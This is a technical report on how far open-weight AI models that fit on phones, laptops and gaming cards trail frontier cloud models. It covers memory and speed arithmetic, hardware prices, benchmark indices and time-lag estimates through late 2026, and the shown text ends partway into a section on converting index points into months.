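# The capability gap between frontier cloud models and open-weight models that run on consumer hardware

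## What fits on a phone, a laptop or a gaming card?

The strongest AI language models run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. Smaller models can run on a phone, a laptop, or a desktop computer with a single gaming graphics card. The capability gap is the difference in ability between these two groups. It matters to anyone who wants to keep data on their own machine or work offline. It also matters for safety policy, because a developer can monitor or switch off a model it hosts but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

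Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Local models are those that anyone can download and run on consumer hardware. The amount of memory a device has limits the size of the model it can run, and how fast it can read that memory limits how fast the model produces text. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of both limits.

### Parameters, tokens and open weights

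A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. Most parameters are weights, meaning numbers that multiply other numbers, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. Model names often include the parameter count, so "27B" means 27 billion parameters. Among models of the same generation and design, one with more parameters usually has more knowledge and skill, but it also needs more memory.

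Models process text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. They generate an answer one token at a time. The model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A 500-token answer takes 500 rounds of this calculation, and in a dense model, the simplest design, every round uses every parameter.

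An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. It is not necessarily open source, since the developer may keep the training data and training code private. Some open-weight models have one billion parameters and others have a trillion, and only the smaller ones run on consumer hardware. In this report, "local models" means these smaller open-weight models, and excludes the proprietary models built into some phones and laptops, such as Google's Gemini Nano. Because local models are a subset of open-weight models, the gap between the frontier and the best local model is always at least as large as the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model of any size.

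Frontier models need a data centre because of their size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists OpenAI's GPT-4 of June 2023 at 1.8 trillion parameters. It gives no count for any other frontier model in the same dataset, and developers of such models rarely publish one. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 1.8 trillion parameters take up 3,600 GB. Compressed to about 4 bits each, they still take up roughly 970 GB, which would fill about 40 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Operators spread such models over many data-centre chips with fast links between them. They also gain from scale, because one pass over the weights can produce the next token for many users' conversations at once, while a laptop makes the same pass for a single conversation.

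### The memory budget

Three things must fit in a device's memory while a model runs:

memory used = weights + key-value cache + overhead

The weights usually take up the most memory. Quantisation shrinks them by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit scheme, the software divides the parameters into small blocks, stores one scale factor for each block, and records each parameter as one of 16 levels on that scale. The scale factors also take space, so the average is slightly above half a byte per parameter. Epoch AI uses a figure of 0.54 bytes. At that size, a 27B model that needs 54 GB at 16 bits needs 14.6 GB, with some loss of quality.

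The key-value cache is working memory for the text. For every token so far, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the calculation for every later token needs them again. Keeping them in memory avoids computing them afresh in each round. The size of the cache is

2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens

so it grows in proportion to the length of the text. Epoch AI assumes 8,000 tokens, one byte per number and the dimensions of a model like those in Meta's Llama family, which gives 6.6 GiB, or a little under 0.9 MB for each token. Overhead covers the graphics software and memory lost to fragmentation. Epoch AI sets it at 2 GiB.

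One detail of units affects the result. Manufacturers state memory in gigabytes (GB) of a billion bytes, according to Epoch AI's conversion, while software counts in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger. Epoch AI works through the budget for two Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090:

| | RTX 4090 (24 GB) | RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 22.37 GiB | 29.80 GiB |
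| Key-value cache, 8,000 tokens | 6.6 GiB | 6.6 GiB |
| Overhead | 2.0 GiB | 2.0 GiB |
| Left for weights | 13.8 GiB | 21.2 GiB |
| Largest model at 4 bits | about 27B | about 40B |

A 27B model on the 24 GB card comes to 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB, which leaves almost nothing to spare.

The weights term is the most certain part of this estimate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 4-bit sizes for several open-weight models, and they closely match 0.54 bytes per parameter: 15 GB for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, 17 GB for Google's Gemma 4 31B, and 63 GB for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion parameters. The cache term is much less certain. Many newer models share keys and values within a layer and need far less than 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens. But reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they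 answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output, and Epoch AI puts the cache for that length at 15 GiB. The ceilings of 27B and 40B are best read as approximate figures for conversations of moderate length.

### The speed limit

A model that fits may still be too slow to use. To produce one token, the processor has to read the weights from memory, and on consumer hardware this reading usually takes longer than the calculation itself. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read per second, therefore sets an upper limit:

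tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple (2026) gives a memory bandwidth of 614 GB/s for its M5 Max laptop chip. A dense 27B model at 4 bits requires reading all 14.6 GB of its weights for each token, which limits the chip to at most about 42 tokens per second (614 ÷ 14.6). The chip must also read the cache, so the limit drops to about 28 tokens per second when Epoch AI's 6.6 GiB of cache is full.

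A mixture-of-experts model can run faster because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Large parts of each layer are split into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts and the shared parts of the model make up the active parameters, the only ones used in the calculation. Qwen3.6 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. At 4 bits it reads 1.6 GB per token, which raises the limit on the same laptop to about 380 tokens per second before accounting for any cache. All 35 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, where they take up 19 GB, because the next token may need different experts.

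The formula predicts the reported speed of a dense model fairly well but greatly overestimates that of a model with few active parameters. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that a dense 70B model, which reads about 40 GB per token, reaches 8 to 12 tokens per second on Apple's M4 Max, which has 546 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The formula gives a limit of just under 14. For gpt-oss-120B, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, it gives about 200 tokens per second on the same chip, but the reported speed is 40 to 60. Reading the cache, calculation and software delays also take time, and their share of the total is larger when there are few weights to read. If the same ratio holds for the model with 3 billion active parameters, a realistic speed on the 614 GB/s laptop is nearer 100 tokens per second than the formula's 380.

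The speed a person needs depends on the task. The Hugging Face post treats 5 tokens per second as the slowest acceptable rate, which may be enough for a short reply but is too slow for a reasoning model. Generating 20,000 tokens takes more than an hour at that rate, compared with almost 8 minutes at 42 tokens per second.

The formula covers only the generation of new text. When a model processes a prompt, it handles many tokens in one pass over the weights, so the limit is more often how fast the processor can calculate. A long document can therefore delay the first word of the answer, even on a machine with ample memory bandwidth.

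### Four classes of device

Consumer hardware falls into four rough classes. Prices are for late 2026 unless the table gives another date, and model sizes assume about 4 bits per parameter.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Typical model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 to 16 GB | roughly 50 to 85 GB/s | about $800 to $1,300 (high-end phones, 2025) | 1B to 4B |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 to 32 GB | 153 to 170 GB/s (Apple M6) | from $1,999 with 16 GB | 8B with 16 GB, about 30B with 32 GB |
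| Gaming card | 24 GB (RTX 4090) or 32 GB (RTX 5090) | 1,008 or 1,792 GB/s | about $6,000 to $7,700 (RTX 5090, card only) | up to 27B or 40B |
| High-memory laptop | 128 GB | 614 GB/s (Apple M5 Max) | about $7,500 | 27B to 120B |

Phones have the least memory available for a model because the operating system and open apps share it. If these take up half of a phone's 12 GB, a 4B model that needs 2 GiB for its weights and perhaps as much again for overhead leaves about 1.6 GiB for the cache. That is workable because small models have fewer and narrower layers, so they need less cache per token. With a memory bandwidth of 70 GB/s, the model can generate at most about 32 tokens per second. An 8B model would take another 2 GiB and halve that maximum speed.

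Apple's 14-inch MacBook Pro with the M6 chip, new in October 2026, can serve as the example of an ordinary laptop, though many people own something cheaper and slower. It starts at $1,999 with 16 GB of memory, according to Tsai's *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)* (2026). MacRumors' *M6 MacBook Pro's 170GB/s Memory Bandwidth Skips Base 16GB Model* (2026) gives the bandwidth as 153 GB/s with 16 GB and 170 GB/s with 24 or 32 GB. If other programs occupy 8 GB, the 32 GB version has about as much room as a 24 GB gaming card. A dense 27B model then fits, but at 170 GB/s it cannot exceed 12 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3.6 35B A3B suits this machine better, provided the text is short enough for the cache to fit beside 19 GB of weights. An 8B model fits comfortably in the 16 GB version.

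A gaming card has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory, and a model has to fit inside it to run at full speed. The high bandwidth of this memory lets a dense 27B model generate up to about 69 tokens per second on the RTX 4090 and about 123 on the RTX 5090. Few gaming cards have as much memory as these two. The RTX 5080, one step below the RTX 5090, has 16 GB, and cheaper cards often have 8 GB. When people say a model "runs on a gaming card", they usually mean the most expensive card in the range.

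That card has also become much more expensive. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, and Epoch AI put its price at under $2,500 when it made its estimates in 2025. TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported that by 8 November 2026 Amazon listed one at $7,679.80, and that neither Lenovo nor HP had a desktop with the card readily available. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that the cheapest air-cooled versions at Newegg, a US retailer, cost at least three times the list price. Cheaper cards have also risen in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price of each card in ten countries, found a 35% increase in three months.

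Laptop prices also rose, but by less. Apple raised the price of its cheapest MacBook Pro by $400 in June 2026 because of a memory chip shortage (Tyson, 2026, *RAM crisis bites Apple as unprecedented Mac and iPad price rises arrive*). It did not raise iPhone prices at that time.

Of the four classes, high-memory laptops hold the largest models. Apple's laptop chips use unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share, so most of the 128 GB is available to a model. A fully equipped 16-inch MacBook Pro with the M5 Max costs $14,549, according to *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out The New OLED MacBook* (Adorno, 2026), but $7,000 of that is for upgrading the storage from 2 TB to 16 TB. Without that upgrade, the laptop costs $7,549, slightly less than an RTX 5090 alone on Amazon, and has four times the card's memory and about a third of its bandwidth. Buyers can't add memory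 later. Apple's middle option, the M5 Pro, comes with up to 64 GB at 307 GB/s. That is too little memory for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights alone take 63 GB.

The 128 GB maximum has held since the M3 Max of November 2023, while bandwidth has grown by about half, from 400 to 614 GB/s. By Epoch AI's method, with 16 GB set aside for other programs, 128 GB has room for about 190 billion parameters at 4 bits. Heavier compression makes room for larger models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters and would take about 153 GB at 4 bits. A programmer known as antirez published an 80.8 GB version, an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter.

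### Open-weight models that do not fit

The largest open-weight models have many hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters and do not fit on any of these devices in normal use. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and takes about 360 GB at 4 bits, almost three times the memory of the largest laptop. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and takes about 540 GB. That is more than even an Apple Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB of memory can hold, and that memory option alone costs $15,500, according to Adorno. Mixture of experts reduces the bytes read per token but not the model's total size. Software can keep part of an oversized model in slower memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

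Anyone can download R1 or Kimi K2, but running them takes a server or rented data-centre chips. Scores for the best open-weight model of any size are therefore a poor guide to what a laptop can do. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models that also carry the R1 name. It had trained them on R1's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI includes two of them, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, among its models for gaming cards. Someone who runs "DeepSeek R1" on a single gaming card is almost certainly running one of these smaller models, which have less than a twentieth of the original's parameters.

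## How is the gap measured?

The gap between local models and the frontier can be expressed as a score gap or a time lag. The score gap is the difference in score between the best frontier model and the best local model on a given date ("fifteen points behind"). The time lag is how long it took a local model to reach a score after a frontier model first reached it ("nine months behind"). Most published figures cover open-weight models of any size, including those too large for consumer hardware, so they give only a lower limit on the gap for models that run on a laptop or gaming card.

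### Points and months

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose the best frontier model scored 100 in January 2024, and the top frontier score then rose steadily within each year to the values below.

| Date | Best frontier model | Best local model | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 110 | 100 | 10 points | 12 months |
| January 2026 | 130 | 115 | 15 points | 9 months |
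| January 2027 | 134 | 128 | 6 points | 13 months |

During 2025 the frontier gained 20 points. By January 2026 the best local model had reached 115, a score the frontier had passed nine months earlier, in April 2025. The score gap had grown by half, while the time lag had shrunk by a quarter. In 2026 the frontier gained only 4 points, and the score gap shrank while the time lag grew.

The score gap equals whatever the frontier gained during the time lag. A faster frontier therefore widens the score gap even if local models stay the same number of months behind. This has probably happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general ability, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. With a constant lag, the score gap would have almost doubled.

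The score gap also depends on how the scale spaces out its points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to all such scales, noting that progress looks like a shallow straight line on the ECI but curves steeply upward when measured by the length of task a model can complete. The time lag avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores and the dates. Stretching one part of the scale changes every score gap there but not the lag. The lag's drawback is that a single release can cut it by months overnight.

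### A common scale from many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No single benchmark can track the gap for long, because once most models solve nearly all of its tasks, their scores bunch together near the top. The benchmark is then said to be saturated. RedMonk's *Open AI Models* (2026) includes GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, only as a record of how open models caught up in the past. Measuring the gap is also difficult because two models often have no benchmark in common.

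Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed both problems with a method adapted from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Epoch AI uses it for the ECI. The method describes each score with three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score changes around that point.

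Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 should increase its score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and by 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%.

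The formula also works backwards, from a score to a capability:

C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

Suppose a frontier model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and a local model has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. The frontier model's capability is 145.4 + 0.36 ÷ 0.08, or about 150. The local model's is 145.4 − 1.10 ÷ 0.21, or about 140. The gap is about 10 ECI points, even though the two models never took the same test.

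Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The difficulties of different benchmarks can be compared because some models were tested on several of them.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point increase was associated with about a doubling of the METR time horizon. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time in tests by the research organisation METR. At that rate, an 8-point gap would correspond to a time horizon about three times as long.

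Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their formula accounted for about 81% of the variation in actual scores on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four. Separate measures matter for local models because a small model may be good at maths but poor at recalling facts, and its single ECI score will then fall somewhere between the two.

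### Weighted averages and preference votes

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes the other widely quoted number. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of November 2026 consists of nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
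|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | office projects that span several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research at the command line | 15% |
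| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | hard knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

A weighted average is easy to follow, and Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions. But the average has no term for difficulty, so every model's score falls if the firm replaces an easy test with a hard one. The ECI can account for the hard test by estimating a higher D for it. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis has a separate scale, the Progress Index. The firm's *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate from item response theory, the same family of methods that Ho and colleagues used.

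Elo ratings, which come from chess, need no answer key. On the website Arena, people see two answers to their own question without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. The ratings are set so that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

where A and B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with an opposing model in place of a benchmark. What it measures is different, though. Voters can prefer a confident wrong answer, and on an easy question they may see no difference between a small model and a large one, which makes the gap look small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also mentions research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

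The Intelligence Index also includes an Elo rating, from the AA-Briefcase test, although AI models do the judging. Artificial Analysis converts a model's rating to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 200-point Elo lead therefore adds 0.1 to the test score and 1.5 points to the whole index.

### Why scores from different versions do not mix

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, fits on a 24 GB gaming card when quantized to 4 bits. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "a truly astonishing model" because it was one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* later gave the model a score of 20. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists it at 303 on the Progress Index.

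The model's score fell from 52 to 20 because the Intelligence Index changed between versions 4.1.1 and 5.0.2, not because the model became worse. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis introduced in January 2026, had ten tests. By version 5.0.1, only AA-Omniscience and CritPt remained, both in revised form, along with successors to Terminal-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam. Some updates affect scores much less. When Artificial Analysis changed its automatic graders in August, it found that most models' scores moved by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7 points.

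Comparing scores from different versions of the index can produce a misleading gap. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led version 4.0 with 60 points. The best open-weight models of any size, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54, 6 points behind (Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026)). Comparing GPT-5.5's 60 with the 20 that Qwen3.8 27B scored on a later version would give a gap of 40 points, but about 30 of them would come from the change of tests. The 6-point gap also can't be compared directly with a gap in ECI points, which are a different unit.

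Comparisons also need to account for each model's settings. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 with the longest reasoning, 16 with the shortest and 10 with reasoning switched off. These scores come from copies running on fast servers, and a compressed copy on a laptop may score lower.

### What counts as catching up?

A time lag needs a rule for deciding when one model has matched another, and the choice of rule can change the answer by months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, give results for two rules. Their study, for Epoch AI, covers open-weight models of any size, including many that need a server. It goes through every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 in five steps:

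1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day.
2. Draw a new set of benchmark scores at random from the full set, so that some scores appear more than once and others drop out, and fit the whole index again. Repeat this many times. Statisticians call this a bootstrap, and it shows how far the estimates depend on which scores happen to exist.
3. Within each of these refits, compare the open-weight model with every earlier frontier model.
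4. Treat a frontier model as matched if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.
5. Find the most recent date on which the open-weight model matched the frontier of the time, and count the days since then.

The lag averaged four months over all the days. The rule in step 4 is generous, since an open-weight model can score below the frontier model in 95% of the refits and still count as level. Epoch AI also calculated a lag of six months using a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's own estimate to be higher than the frontier model's.

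Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows where the difference comes from. Its estimate in the study's data is 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Under the strict rule, it had matched the frontier only as it stood before Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so at the end of April it was about five and a half months behind. But the 90% intervals overlap heavily, running from 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and from 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 may well come out ahead in one refit out of twenty. The lag would then drop by at least three weeks, because GPT-5.2 did not take the lead until 11 December.

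The score gap doesn't require such a rule because it is calculated with one subtraction per day. It averaged 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Another method compares models on individual benchmarks instead of a common scale. *How far behind are open models?*, a post by a team that runs WeirdML, sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, mostly 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model of any size doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The team discarded a threshold if an important model had not been tested on the benchmark and would probably have changed the result, which left about 110 data points.

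This method measures how long past gaps lasted before open-weight models closed them. It does not measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's best frontier model, which will be known only once one does.

Lags for open-weight models of any size in the first half of 2026 differ widely from one method to another:

| Scale | When the open-weight model counts as level | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
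| Intelligence Index | its score equals a proprietary model's | 3.4 months (one model, GLM-5.2) |
| ECI | it is not significantly behind | 4 months |
| ECI | its estimate is higher | 6 months |
| 9 public benchmarks | it crosses the same threshold | 4 to 6 months |
| 8 private benchmarks | it crosses the same threshold | 8 to 10 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gets the 3.4-month figure by matching GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with GPT-5.4. That figure makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier because it describes the newest one, while Epoch AI's averages include days when the best open-weight model was already several months old. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* does a similar calculation with the ECI instead of the Intelligence Index and gets a noticeably different curve.

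### Which way the known biases push

The largest difference in the table is between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions are not published. Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, so they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune models to do well on them. If open-weight developers do this more than frontier developers, public scores understate the gap, and *How far behind are open models?* puts the effect at almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also cites weaker results on private benchmarks as a reason its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low.

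Some of that difference may have other causes. To protect private questions, testers often run a Chinese developer's model through another company instead of the developer's own service, and that company may run it slightly badly. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Testers also usually run more closed models, which gives those models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. These factors would all make the measured private lag too long. Among the public benchmarks, the first open-weight crossings on Humanity's Last Exam are all based on self-reported scores, which probably makes the measured lag there too short. But the public and private benchmarks show the same trend over time, and the difference between them is large, so it is fairly safe to conclude that public tests understate the gap. The factor of two is much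 less certain.

There seems to be no similar comparison for models that fit on consumer hardware, so although small models may be tuned just as heavily, nobody has measured how much this shortens their lag. Artificial Analysis has been moving towards private tests, partly to prevent gaming. It reported that tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of version 4.3 of its index, up from 40% in version 4.2. If open-weight models are weaker on such tests, this change alone will tend to widen the gap on the index.

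Missing scores, by contrast, mostly make the gap look larger than it is. If nobody has tested the best local model, the comparison has to use a weaker one. In the data for Epoch AI's May study, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B have no ECI, although both fit on a gaming card. Epoch AI's current method requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. A small model can fall short of this requirement even with many results, if it scores near the top on old benchmarks and near zero on new ones. The Intelligence Index also has missing scores after each new version. On 2 November, Raschka (2026, *AA Intelligence Index*) looked up the 110 models in his online gallery of model designs and found that Artificial Analysis had pages for 87 of them but overall version 5.0 scores for only 15.

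Having few scores can also make a model's lag look shorter, because fewer scores usually mean a wider interval, and a model with a wide interval more easily counts as "not significantly behind". In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-120B, which fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory, has an estimate of 140.8 and an interval almost 13 points wide. OpenAI's hosted o3-mini has a similar estimate, 141.6, but an interval of 9 points. The generous matching rule would be least suitable for local models, because they tend to have the fewest scores.

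Saturated tests make the score gap look smaller. By Epoch AI's formula, two models with ECIs of 142 and 150 should score 33% and 72% on ARC-AGI, but 99.0% and 99.8% on an easier test with the same slope and a difficulty of 120. Faulty questions can hide the gap further. Stanford HAI cites a review of widely used benchmarks that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K. The common remedy is to replace the test, as Artificial Analysis did in September 2026 when it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Very hard tests can also hide a gap, because two local models of quite different ability may both score close to zero.

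Finally, Epoch AI's index may omit the best model in existence. It covers only models with enough public results, and Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for example, is marked as unreleased in the data and has no score. Leaving such models out makes the frontier look weaker, so the published gap understates, by an unknown amount, how far local models trail the best AI that exists. This doesn't matter to someone choosing between a laptop and a subscription, who can't use a model that is unavailable outside the laboratory.

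## How large is the gap at the end of 2026?

In late November 2026, the best local models for a gaming card scored 20 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, and the best frontier model scored 65. Those local models were about as capable as the frontier had been 12 to 16 months earlier. The best models for phones trailed the frontier by 20 months or more. The best models for a laptop with 128 GB of memory scored slightly higher than those for a gaming card, but the difference was too small to show up in the time lag.

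Each score gap is between models scored on the same version of the same index. The time lags are rougher because they depend on a conversion between indices.

### Gaming cards and 32 GB laptops

The three strongest models in this class have between 26 and 35 billion parameters and are almost level. The table below uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. The December scores come from the German edition of Artificial Analysis' table of small open-weight models, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, and the November scores come from the English edition.

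| Model | Developer | Parameters (active) | 20 November | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4 35B A3B | Alibaba | 35B (3B) | not listed | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26B (5.4B) | not listed | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33B | 306 | 299 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA | Institute of Foundation Models | 36B (4B) | 281 | 275 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30B | 267 | 268 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | Alibaba | 35B (3B) | 261 | 260 |
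| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7B | 263 | 256 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31B | 254 | 253 |

Several scores changed between the two dates although the models stayed the same, probably because the Progress Index, like the ECI, is fitted jointly to all results. New results for one model can therefore change the scores of others. Artificial Analysis may also have added or corrected results for these models. In November, for instance, it regraded all models on CritPt v2, a physics test, after the test's authors improved the grading.

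The newer models' scores changed most. Nanbeige4.3-33B and K2 Horizon 7B each lost 7 points, while Gemma 4 31B, which dates from April, lost one. A new model's score is usually based on fewer results, so each additional result changes it more. Differences of a few points therefore don't reliably show which model is better. The top three are effectively tied, and Qwen3.8 27B, which had 303 points in November and came fourth in December, is probably close behind. The fall in the top score from 306 to 300 does not mean that local models got worse.

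At 4 bits per parameter, Inkling 2 Mini takes about 14 GB, the least of the three leading models, so it fits on a 24 GB card with room for a long conversation. Qwen4 35B A3B takes 19 GB and Nanbeige4.3-33B takes 18 GB. On the same card, each leaves only 3 to 4 GiB for the key-value cache, which may be enough for short texts or for a model with a compact cache. Both fit more easily on a 32 GB card.

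On an ordinary laptop with 32 GB of memory and 170 GB/s of bandwidth, speed matters more. Nanbeige4.3-33B, a dense model, can't reach 10 tokens per second, while Qwen4 35B A3B has a theoretical limit of about 105. The limit for Inkling 2 Mini is harder to calculate because, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), it is a looped transformer, which sends each token through some of its layers more than once. If the laptop has to read those layers again on every pass, the model will run more slowly than a non-looped model with the same 5.4 billion active parameters.

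Muse Glimmer is better known than any of the three. *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) reported its release in August. By December the model was about 30 points behind the leaders, although it has more parameters than Inkling 2 Mini.

### The distance to the frontier

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* scores both open-weight and proprietary frontier models on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, whereas its Progress Index tables for open-weight models omit the proprietary ones. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon had about 61 and 60. The two Gemini scores are inferred from cost. The models with 61 and 60 points cost $6.44 and $7.76 per task, which fits Artificial Analysis' report that Neon scores slightly higher than Carbon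 at about 17% lower cost.

Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B each scored 20, which was 45 points below Claude Fable 5.2 and 40 points below the lowest-scoring of the four frontier models.

The best open-weight model of any size was much closer to the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 19 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The difference between large and small open-weight models therefore accounts for most of the 45-point gap for models that run on gaming cards.

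The frontier score also depends on how much computing the developer offers. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its maximum reasoning setting, which cost an average of $26.54 per task. Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.59 per task on a rented server. At lower settings, a frontier model's advantage is smaller than the table shows.

Scores depend on how hard the tests are, so a local model that scores 20, or 31% of the frontier score, does not necessarily have 31% of the frontier's ability. Low scores are especially hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis gives 5 of the 100 points for not inventing answers, so a model could earn all five by answering "I don't know" to every factual question.

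Such hard tests can hide a difference between two weaker models. Muse Glimmer scored 6, the same as Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which has less than a seventeenth as many parameters. But on the Progress Index in early December, Muse Glimmer was 39 points ahead.

### Converting points into months

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index dates from October 2026 and cannot yet be used to calculate the time lag directly, because the November leaderboard has no scores for older frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

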